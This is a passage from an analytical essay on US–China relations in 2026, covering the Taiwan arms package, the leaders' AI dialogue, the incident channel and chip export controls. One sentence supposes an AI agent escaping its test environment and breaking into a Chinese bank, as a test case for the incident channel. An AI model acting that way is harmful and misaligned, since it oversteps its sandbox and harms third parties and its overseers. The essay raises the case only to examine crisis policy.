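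The prospect of losing Chinese cooperation seems to have had more effect on Washington than actual suspensions. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* counts three earlier pauses in American arms sales, in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015, and says that Washington's worries about cooperation with Beijing were often responsible. These pauses are stronger evidence for Chinese leverage than anything that followed Pelosi's visit. They also suggest that an actual suspension achieves so little because it leaves Washington with less to lose by approving the next sale.

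The 2022 suspension left the United States with fewer ways to reach Chinese commanders during the balloon dispute. The United States also had more trouble sending Chinese migrants home as arrivals rose. The Border Patrol encountered about 24,000 Chinese citizens at the southern border in fiscal year 2023, up from about 2,000 the year before. The suspension did not cause all of that difficulty, because China had been slow to take its citizens back even before Pelosi's visit. On climate, the suspension mainly delayed the working group. China installed more solar power in 2023 than any country ever had in a year, as one would expect if its emissions policy does not depend on talks with Washington.

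The suspensions also hurt China, though less obviously. Its pilots and sailors face the same risk of collision as the Americans. It has also spent years trying to recover fugitives and stolen money from the United States, yet it suspended legal assistance that might have helped. A government interested only in bargaining would probably have kept that assistance going. Either Beijing was angry enough to accept the loss, or it had been getting so little help that it had little to lose.

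Anger at an American wrong explains why Beijing suspended talks better than why it resumed them. Beijing resumed talks in 2009, 2011, 2023 and 2025 without any American promise to end arms sales, so the original grievance remained each time. Beijing's interest in successful summits and in a fresh start with a new president fits the timing much better.

### The arms package and the warnings of 2026

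At Bali, Xi told Biden that Taiwan was the "first red line" the United States must not cross. In Beijing in May 2026, he warned Trump that their countries could "come into conflict" if the issue was handled badly. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) recalled the warning six months later. This threat is vaguer but more serious than the cancellation of talks.

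The immediate issue was the $14 billion arms package. It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a radar that covers every direction, all for Taiwan's T-Dome air defense network, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). Congress informally cleared the package in January, but by early November the White House had not sent the formal notification required for the sale to go ahead, according to the German Marshall Fund. The package was still awaiting Trump's approval when he met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19.

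The administration says American forces need the weapons. In May officials said they were checking whether stockpiles were sufficient for operations against Iran, and in June Rubio described the package as "under review". A shortage is plausible, since Patriot interceptors are among the weapons a war with Iran uses up fastest. But the Financial Times reported that the administration had planned to notify Congress in February and held back after criticism from Beijing. The war began on February 28, so it does not explain the first delay well, although military planners may have been saving munitions beforehand.

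Summits probably explain more of it. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA analyst of China, told the Financial Times in May that Beijing knew Trump would not end arms sales and mainly wanted the announcement delayed until after Xi's visit to Washington in September, to save Xi embarrassment. Trump still did not approve the sale after the visit. Analysts then suggested that he might wait because he and Xi were due to meet twice more before the end of the year, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026). Leaders who meet this often will nearly always have another meeting ahead that a large arms sale could spoil.

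The arms package may also be split up or reduced. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted in May that Beijing would use visits by Colby or Hegseth to get the sale delayed, divided or downgraded. By October an American official was saying the chances of splitting it into smaller parts "have gone way up", eNCA reported. Some Taiwanese officials said they did not mind the sale being split as long as the weapons arrived. The German Marshall Fund recommends notifying Congress of a small part first, which suggests that dividing the sale could be a way to restart it as well as a favor to Beijing.

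In September, Xi went beyond asking for delay and urged Trump to "maintain the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence", according to the German Marshall Fund. "Maintain" implies that Trump already held this position. Trump had come close in May, when he said that he was "not looking to have somebody go independent", but he did not adopt Xi's wording in September. IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026) reports that Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander Yui, took comfort that neither government had included Taiwan in its list of summit results. He was still asking for the weapons to come as soon as possible.

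In Shenzhen, Xi warned that the United States "should do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid "major disruptions" to the relationship, according to Xinhua's English version. ABC News translated the same remark as "must keep doing the right thing", to avoid "great turbulence". Xi was asking for a change in American policy unless he said "keep", which would express some satisfaction with it, most obviously with the missing arms package. AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) pointed out that the readout did not mention arms sales.

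Beijing has therefore obtained a long delay in 2026 without formally suspending anything. Chinese pressure may not have caused the delay, because Trump also wants trade deals and good summits for his own reasons. The German Marshall Fund argues that China nevertheless sees the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of the sales, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier China will be when it ends. If Trump approves the package, Beijing will be able to suspend several forms of cooperation that did not exist in 2022, including the AI dialogue.

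## How leaders' meetings open the way to AI talks

Under Beijing's position, someone has to decide what state the overall relationship is in before officials can start work on a single issue, and Beijing prefers that the two leaders do this. The leaders meet, agree on how to describe the relationship and name the subjects their governments will discuss. Officials then hold the talks. The two governments have followed this sequence on AI twice, under Biden in 2023 and 2024 and under Trump in 2026.

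When Trump said in July 2026 that he and Xi would discuss AI, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that meetings between heads of state play an "irreplaceable" guiding role in the US–China relationship. He added that China was willing to carry out what the two leaders had already agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

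The sequence probably also protects Chinese officials. Xi makes the main decisions on the United States, so an official who discusses a sensitive technology with Americans is safer if he can cite an agreement Xi made. American officials need this protection less, but they also save announcements for summits, so the sequence is not purely a Chinese preference.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

At the Woodside summit on November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channels and to hold talks between their governments on AI. Officials took six months to arrange the AI talks. Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, discussed the plan in Bangkok in January 2024, and Blinken announced in Beijing in April that the two sides would meet within weeks.

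American and Chinese officials held one day of AI talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The two governments issued separate summaries rather than a joint text. The Chinese summary included a complaint about American technology restrictions.

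Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima that November. According to both governments' readouts, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022. Less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Xi had therefore agreed to something Washington wanted, but the statement had no means of verification and did not cover the use of AI in early-warning systems or conventional weapons.

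When Xi agreed to this, Beijing had been refusing to hold arms control consultations since July because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two presidents still agreed on a sentence about nuclear arms, even though their officials were not meeting to discuss them. This is good evidence that Chinese leaders can make exceptions that their officials cannot.

The Lima statement did not lead to a second round of AI talks. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University's AI governance center in Shanghai, dates the standstill to early 2025, when the second Trump administration took office and the next round never reached the agenda. That date leaves out the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration, which also passed without another session. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese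 experts are cautiously optimistic*, puts the freeze at two years.

It is unclear which side caused the freeze. Beijing announced a suspension of climate talks in 2022, but it never announced one for the AI talks. The two countries spent the spring of 2025 raising tariffs on each other, and given Beijing's position, one would expect an AI dialogue to lapse during a trade war. But the new American administration also showed little interest in the subject. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

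Talks that depend on leaders may not survive a change of leader. The AI talks that Biden and Xi agreed to did not outlast Biden's presidency. Ng reports that Trump also tied good relations to the two leaders personally, warmly telling Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

### How the 2026 dialogue began

Better relations alone did not revive the talks. When Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce in South Korea in the fall of 2025, Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation, but the two governments took about another six months to agree to hold AI talks.

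A new American model seems to have made the talks more urgent. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum on the May summit, says that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. She says they then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. She thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to support an agreement on misuse and crisis communication. Scott Bessent reacted similarly, telling Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model."

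Trade officials from both countries were already discussing AI before the presidents met in Beijing, according to Fudan University, so they did not strictly need the leaders' permission to talk. The leaders turned these quiet discussions into an official dialogue. When reporters asked beforehand about plans for AI talks, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson would not confirm them, saying only that the two sides were in contact about arrangements for Trump's visit, according to an earlier Fudan University article.

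At the summit of May 13–15, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The first session took place on September 20, during the trade consultations in New York. Xinhua reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent led the American side, which also included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer.

Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later, so the officials in New York were preparing for that summit as much as following up on the last one. On Sunday, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By Friday, the two presidents had acted on the idea by agreeing to set up the AI incident channel, whereas after Woodside it had taken six months just to hold a meeting.

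Because the agreement was reached quickly, it left some details unsettled. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz 2026, Axios) reported that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the governments to use the channel, or what they would tell each other. If an AI agent built by an American company escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington might regard this as a crime for the police or as a commercial secret, while Beijing might regard it as an attack. Unless the two governments settle beforehand whether such a case counts, they could end up arguing during the crisis about whether to use the channel.

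### The session due by November

The Washington agreement also called for another session of the dialogue by November. Neither government appears to have announced the session, and it is unclear whether it took place.

Bessent had raised expectations for the Shenzhen meeting, saying in New York on November 10 that it would "advance" the dialogue, The Straits Times reported. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026) that he planned to make AI a focus of consultations with the Chinese side during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. It also reported that he still hoped to build the incident channel with China, which suggests that the channel was not yet working seven weeks after the presidents approved it.

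Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. The Chinese readout, published in English by Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination on safety and human control. It does not mention a session of the dialogue. Bessent did not mention one either when he described the trip to CNBC the next day, in remarks carried by AsiaOne.

The two governments may count the presidents' own exchange as the session. But Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing AI models, and an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran would have left little time for that. Officials may also have met without announcing it, but the Chinese Commerce Ministry would probably have reported another AI session. It reported the one in September and, according to Ng, announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on November 13.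 Most likely, the session was postponed or reduced to a few minutes of the summit.

Whatever form the November exchange took, its only reported result was the understanding on military AI. Bessent said in one account that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and in another, narrower account that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the summit that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

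It is also a weaker commitment than the Lima statement, which both governments published. In November, only the American side described an agreement, while Xi talked about what the two countries should do.

### AI talks as part of the relationship

Speaking on September 28 about the AI dialogue with the United States, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI worldwide, Xinhua reported. But he said exchanges with the United States were also a path toward "AI for good and for all" and were "integral to the vision of a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

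Like Wang Yi's oasis statement, Guo's second reason assumes that functional cooperation depends on the overall relationship. Wang was explaining why such cooperation might fail, while Guo was explaining why it should continue. Their tone differs because Beijing presents the position as a warning when relations are bad and as an invitation when they are good.

AI talks can be part of good relations and still continue in bad times. To conclude that bad relations must end the talks, Beijing would need the further premise that good relations are necessary for them. Chinese officials asserted that premise about climate cooperation in 2021 and have not withdrawn it. If Washington sold Taiwan a large quantity of weapons, a spokesperson could say, consistently with Guo's statement, that the sale had damaged the constructive relationship of strategic stability and that a dialogue belonging to that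 relationship could not go on as before.

Guo's sentence could also support the opposite conclusion, that Beijing has a reason to protect the AI dialogue when relations sour. If the dialogue helps stabilize the relationship, canceling it during a crisis would make the relationship less stable, and Washington could quote Guo to make that argument.

Other Chinese statements from 2026 fit the first reading better, because they start with the relationship and present the AI talks as following from it. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) appeared in June under Zhong Sheng, a pen name that the Communist Party's main newspaper uses for commentary on foreign affairs. It first says that relations have been generally stable and that both sides have accepted the new formula. It then describes joint work on AI as "a concrete step toward implementing the consensus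 reached by the two heads of state". China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, followed the same order at the November dinner where Bessent set out his hopes for Shenzhen. According to 凤凰网, he spoke first about the two presidents' visits and their agreement on the relationship, and then about expanding cooperation in trade, science and technology, and culture.

Bessent takes the American view that issues can be handled separately. He told CNBC that the two countries' competition for supremacy in AI would not affect their understanding on military AI, but no Chinese official has promised this.

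So far, Beijing has not treated every American move as a reason to stop talking about AI. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips on November 16, and Xi still called for closer communication on AI three days later. But he was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit that week and had good reason to want it to go smoothly, so he might react differently at another time.

### American and Chinese accounts

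The two governments have described most steps differently, though they have rarely contradicted each other.

| Step | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI | Government talks on AI, listed with other areas of cooperation |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
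| Beijing, May 2026 | A "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A government dialogue to promote AI development and improve its governance |
| New York, September 2026 | Talks focused on an incident channel | The first AI dialogue held under the trade mechanism |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | A dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and an incident channel |
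| Shenzhen, November 2026 | An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions | A call by Xi for more communication on safety and for human control |

The accounts differed most in May. Bessent announced the talks on CNBC after the first day of the summit and later ranked them among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside the trade and investment talks. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on May 17, does not mention AI. It covers the relationship formula, Iran, North Korea, the two new boards, rare earths, aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry.

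The next day a reporter asked Guo about the American list of results, and he began with the "new vision" for the relationship, according to CGTN's *China to implement consensus reached by two heads of state with US* (2026). On May 19 the state broadcaster CCTV asked him about AI, and he said that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue, according to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) presented this as confirmation of Bessent's earlier statement. The White House may have omitted AI because the two sides had settled only on an intention to talk, or because it was addressing the farmers and manufacturers named in the fact sheet's title. Beijing had just gained a new formula for the relationship, and an early example of that formula was more useful to it than to Washington.

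By September the two texts were much closer. The White House said that the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", using its abbreviation for super intelligence. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". The two sides had evidently negotiated this sentence but let each other choose what to call the technology.

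Washington and Beijing still explain the talks differently. Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that the American lead was why China was interested in guardrails. The People's Daily attributes the talks to stable relations and an agreement between leaders. If Bessent is right, Beijing should lose interest once Chinese models catch up, however friendly the two presidents are. The People's Daily's explanation implies that the talks should survive a change in the technological balance but not a quarrel over Taiwan.

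The governments also disagree about how the dialogue relates to the rest of the world. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the summit results came out, Guo told reporters that China wants the United Nations at the center of global governance. Both governments can continue the bilateral talks without settling this disagreement, as long as the talks stay limited to exchanging views and reporting incidents.

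### AI inside the trade talks

In 2024 diplomats and national security officials ran the AI talks. In 2026 He Lifeng and Bessent, who also negotiate tariffs, took the lead. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said on September 24 that follow-up work will also continue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The spokesperson listed the AI dialogue alongside tariff cuts, the new trade and investment boards, and an extension of the trade truce.

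David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, moved to an advisory role in March 2026, and Fudan University suggests that this helped make Bessent the main American voice on AI with China. A vice-premier and a treasury secretary can get decisions from their presidents faster than the officials who went to Geneva could. But neither is an AI specialist, and a treasury secretary naturally worries about threats to the financial system. Bessent's May proposal aimed to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists, which both governments can support without limiting their own actions.

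This arrangement is less suited to military uses of AI. At the Washington summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported, but their defense officials handle that work. Yet Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. He has no authority over weapons, so the understanding will mean little until the Pentagon and the Chinese military say how they will apply it.

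Including AI in the trade talks also makes it easier to exchange cooperation on AI for something else. The delegations in Geneva could not cut tariffs, but Bessent and He Lifeng can discuss both an incident channel and import duties. Bessent will also chair the American side of the Board of Investment. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina, expects that role to give the Treasury more say over where Chinese companies can invest in the United States. If Washington wants the incident channel more than Beijing does, Bessent is now the obvious person for Beijing to ask for a concession in return. His power to grant one is limited, because the Commerce Department administers the export controls on chips and he has disagreed with its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over them.

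This arrangement lets negotiators link issues without announcing it. A negotiator who wants a better tariff offer can say that the tariff discussion ran long and left no time for AI, rather than suspend the AI dialogue.

The trade truce is fragile. It was due to expire in November 2026, and the two governments have extended it only to January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi will probably have to decide what happens next when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they let the truce lapse and the trade teams stop meeting, the AI dialogue would stop too, even if neither government had a complaint about AI.

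The trade teams might well keep meeting, however. In October 2025 Trump threatened China with an additional 100 percent tariff over its new rare earth export controls, and about two weeks later He Lifeng and Bessent were negotiating in Kuala Lumpur. A tariff war quickly hurts both economies, so both governments have a strong reason to keep negotiating. The AI dialogue might then be neglected, because negotiators trying to stop a tariff increase within days would have little time to discuss model testing.

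AI talks may be safest from a Taiwan crisis if they are part of the trade mechanism. Each time Beijing cut off other contacts over Taiwan, it left trade talks alone. It would find it easier to suspend an AI dialogue run by the Foreign Ministry or attached to the military channels.

The AI incident channel could outlast the dialogue if the two governments kept it separate from the negotiators, much as the defense telephone link outlasted the talks that Beijing suspended in 2022. Neither government has said which ministry or agency will answer the incident channel.

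## Chip controls and equal treatment as conditions in AI talks

Beijing's main grievance in AI talks with the United States is US export controls on chips. Developers train advanced AI models on specialized chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs and Taiwan's TSMC makes. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most powerful ones to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. Chinese officials say such restrictions deny China an equal chance to develop AI.

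Beijing has made both demands and complaints about chip controls, but its public accounts of the 2024 and 2026 talks contain no precondition. Beijing would be setting a precondition if it refused to meet until Washington lifted the controls. Chinese officials make a demand when they attend the talks and ask Washington to lift the controls, and the talks can continue even if Washington refuses. Officials can also complain about the controls, for example at a press briefing, without asking for anything in the AI talks.

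| What Beijing raises | Where | Type |
|---|---|---|
| American restrictions on chips and other AI technology | A trade visit in 2023, the Geneva talks in 2024, press statements in November 2026 | A demand in 2023, a complaint since |
| Equal rights to develop AI, with no exclusive blocs | Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023, and later texts | General complaint |
| The United Nations as the main channel for governing AI | Geneva talks in 2024, press briefing in September 2026 | A position stated in talks and outside them; Beijing holds bilateral talks anyway |
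| Respect, fairness and reciprocity | Statements on the overall relationship, 2026 | The nearest thing to a precondition, though Beijing has not used it as one |
| Taiwan | Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | A separate warning, not tied to AI |

### The two accounts of Geneva

Each government complained about the other in its summary of the May 2024 Geneva meeting. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese side "made clear its solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI. PBS carried a slightly different translation, in which China took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". The Chinese phrase is standard for a formal protest.

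The White House (2024) account does not mention restrictions. It says that the United States stressed the need for AI systems to be safe, secure and trustworthy, and "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". The Chinese summary omits that accusation, and PBS noted that the American spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse she meant. The Chinese summary does not name chips, and Beijing may also have had in mind Biden's 2023 order limiting American investment in Chinese AI companies.

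The two complaints are closely related, because Washington justifies its chip controls mainly by saying that China would use the chips for its military and for surveillance. American officials who raise Chinese misuse of AI are therefore giving the reason for the controls, and Chinese officials can hardly answer without mentioning the controls. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the controls. China sent officials from its industry and science ministries and its economic planning agency, whose work includes building up the country's AI sector.

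Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described the meeting as having "very limited consensus" and no material outcome. But China did not present its protest as a reason to stop talking. In the same summary, it said it was ready to work with other countries, including the United States, on global AI standards, and both sides reaffirmed their commitment to what their presidents had agreed at Woodside.

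A week later, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, called the protest a key point of the Chinese readout and argued that governments cannot "fully compartmentalise" talks on an issue like AI from the wider relationship. The protest shows that a dispute over trade and technology had entered a meeting about safety. But China stayed despite its protest, and six months later Xi agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons with the chip controls still in force, which suggests that even partial compartmentalization can be useful.

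### Equal rights and the United Nations

China had set out its wider terms seven months before Geneva. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing on October 18, 2023, a day after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. China must have drafted the text earlier, so it was not a reply. The initiative says all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, as well as technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also supports discussions at the United Nations about a new international body to govern AI.

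The document names no country, but most readers would have easily recognized the reference to the United States and its chip controls. It also includes much that American safety researchers would endorse, such as testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them under human control. Beijing sees no conflict between these aims and an equal right to develop AI. It holds that safety rules should apply to everyone and should not determine who can have the technology.

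China has kept to these terms in later texts. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". The United States supported it because it did not oblige anyone to sell chips to China. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

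Beijing also worries that safety could become an excuse for holding China back. In September 2026, when American AI companies were calling for slower development, the Foreign Ministry objected and warned against "fear-mongering", according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). China wants talks about AI risk, but it does not want them to end with Chinese developers slowing down while they are behind.

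Washington rejects the UN part of this program. In September, Michael Kratsios warned against letting dialogue drift toward global governance and rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. But Washington is open to some international coordination. At the G7 summit in June, the administration and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, according to Curi and Caputo. China is not in the G7, so the plan closely resembles the exclusive groups that the 2023 initiative opposes.

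Beijing has not made the UN's role a precondition for bilateral talks. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo Jiakun spoke about the new dialogue on September 28 in response to a reporter who had suggested that it was closer to the American model of AI governance than to China's. The question gave Beijing a good opportunity to insist on the UN first, if it had wanted to.

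### Whether chips belong in safety talks

Beijing applies its fairness argument to AI when it raises chip controls. Washington wants China's help in making AI safe but is trying to keep China from building the most advanced systems. By this reasoning, a safety agreement would help protect an American lead, and China would be helping to contain itself. Chinese officials seldom spell out all these steps, but the argument explains why they protested about restrictions at a meeting on AI risk.

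The argument gives China a reason to resent the arrangement, but it does not show that safety work is impossible without chips. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies jointly controlled exports to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. Moscow disliked the controls but still signed arms control treaties with Washington because it wanted to avoid a nuclear war. China likewise agreed to the Geneva talks, the Lima statement and the AI incident channel while the chip controls were in place.

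A more practical reason for China's caution is that officials who explain how they test advanced models may also reveal how capable Chinese models are. American officials could use that information to decide which chips to restrict next. Even a report through the AI incident channel could reveal that a Chinese laboratory has a model capable of causing the incident. Beijing therefore has good reason to limit what it shares, but the two countries could still cooperate while the chip controls remain in place.

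The United States treats export controls as a security matter that is not open to negotiation. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked her to ease the controls. She told reporters that she had refused because the United States does not negotiate on national security. The Trump administration took a similar position at the first session of the US–China AI dialogue in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. It describes these controls as the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

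Washington has sensible reasons to exclude chip controls from AI talks. If an advanced chip could help China design weapons or break into American networks, setting up a hotline would not make up for selling it. Trading chips for each safety meeting would also give Beijing a reason to withhold cooperation.

But the second Trump administration has negotiated over export controls several times. In July 2025 it let Nvidia resume sales to China of a weaker chip, the H20, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare earth magnets. That November, as part of the trade truce, it suspended for a year a rule extending export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended its new rare earth controls in return. In December, Trump approved sales of a much stronger Nvidia chip, the H200, and said the US government would receive 25 percent of the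 proceeds, a condition that does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military.

So Greer described the New York agenda accurately, but the general claim that Washington does not bargain over export controls is no longer true. It bargains over them in trade talks, and the same officials now run the AI dialogue. Even in their own statements, these officials find it hard to keep export controls separate from AI. Before the New York session, Scott Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "bifurcation of our two systems", as Curi and Caputo reported. The two countries' AI systems are splitting partly because Chinese companies cannot freely buy American chips.

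According to the Al Jazeera report *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), the two governments were to continue discussing AI and technology transfer licensing after Xi's state visit. The mention of licensing may mean that export controls were under discussion after all. It could also refer to Chinese companies licensing their technology to American ones, which Washington wants in industries such as batteries.

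### The chips Beijing did not accept

The H200 complicates Beijing's complaint about chip controls because Washington approved the sales and Beijing held them up. Lizzi Lee, in the DigiChina forum on the May summit, says earlier openings for the H200 were "effectively dead on arrival" because Beijing slowed purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. In her account, China's leading AI companies want the chips, especially for work that Chinese processors cannot yet do, but security officials will accept them only as a short-term bridge while China builds its own industry.

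Four months later the chips were still not moving, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The report came a few days before Xi's state dinner in Washington, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was an expected guest.

Beijing can object to American chip controls and still turn down American chips without contradicting itself. Washington had blocked sales of the H20 only months before allowing them again, so Beijing might reasonably prefer chips made in China to a supply that could be cut off at short notice. But the delay weakens the claim that American controls are what deprives Chinese developers of computing power, because for some months in 2026 their own government was also depriving them of it.

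If Beijing sees imported chips as a form of dependence, Washington will not win much cooperation by approving more of them. Chipmaking equipment would probably be a more attractive offer, because China could use it to make its own chips, but it would also be the hardest concession for Washington to take back.

### The curbs before Shenzhen

By September 2026, Beijing's public language about AI talks was milder than it had been after Geneva. Xinhua covered the AI discussions in New York in a single sentence that contained no complaint. According to Xinhua, Wang Yi said after the Washington summit that the two presidents had called for their countries to use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", and had agreed to prevent its misuse together. The remark about guarding against each other sounds like a polite objection to export controls, although Wang attributed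 it to Trump as well. The agreement on misuse adopts a concern that Washington had raised in Geneva, partly as an accusation against China.

The US Commerce Department tested this friendlier approach on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, by issuing a rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology". The rule aims to stop Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips from renting time on them in foreign data centers. Data centers anywhere in the world will need an American license to provide large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling to China.

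Two Chinese ministries protested the next day. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. A spokesperson said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", and hoped Washington would return to settling differences through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

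In their statements, both ministries treated the rule as a trade and technology dispute. Neither mentioned the AI dialogue, even though the rule concerned AI, its title used Trump's own name for the technology, and Guo had spoken about the dialogue at length seven weeks earlier.

It is less clear which agreement the rule broke. According to Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina, Trump and Xi pledged in South Korea in October 2025 that neither side would take steps the other regarded as a major escalation, especially new American chip controls or Chinese controls on rare earths. Triolo thought the two presidents had failed to reaffirm the pledge in May. If it still held, Beijing had a fair complaint, because the test was whether China regarded the rule as an escalation, and it plainly did. Washington could reply that it was closing a gap in existing controls, and that the House of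 Representatives had passed a bill on the same subject in January.

The summit went ahead, and Xinhua reported that Xi asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. In his reported remarks, he did not make withdrawal of the rule a condition for continuing the AI talks.

Beijing had better ways to retaliate than suspending the AI dialogue. Trump had doubts about AI guardrails, so he might not have minded losing the talks very much. Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage because American manufacturers need them and China dominates their supply. Stan (2026) noted in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that a deadline in the minerals deal was approaching as Beijing considered its response.

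Chinese officials could nevertheless bring the dialogue into the dispute. They say that the AI talks carry out what the two presidents agreed, and that the November rule departs from what they agreed. A spokesperson could justify suspending the talks by combining these two statements.

### Whether Taiwan is a condition

The link between AI talks and Taiwan is an inference from Beijing's general position. None of the main Chinese statements on the talks makes them conditional on American conduct over Taiwan. These statements include the summary of the Geneva meeting, Wang's September briefing, Guo's remarks on the dialogue, the two ministries' protests in November and the Shenzhen readout.

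The Shenzhen readout puts AI and Taiwan closest together. In Xinhua's English version, Xi's warning about Taiwan immediately follows his sentence on AI, but he warns of disruption to relations as a whole and does not mention the AI talks. Chinese readouts routinely cover several unrelated subjects in a row, so the order is very weak evidence that he was linking the two.

Wang's definition of respect includes respect for Beijing's position on Taiwan, and Guo, in the Global Times translation, called the AI dialogue an "inherent element" of a relationship based on respect. Together, these official statements imply that a large arms sale to Taiwan would also violate the basis for the AI dialogue, but Beijing has not said so publicly.

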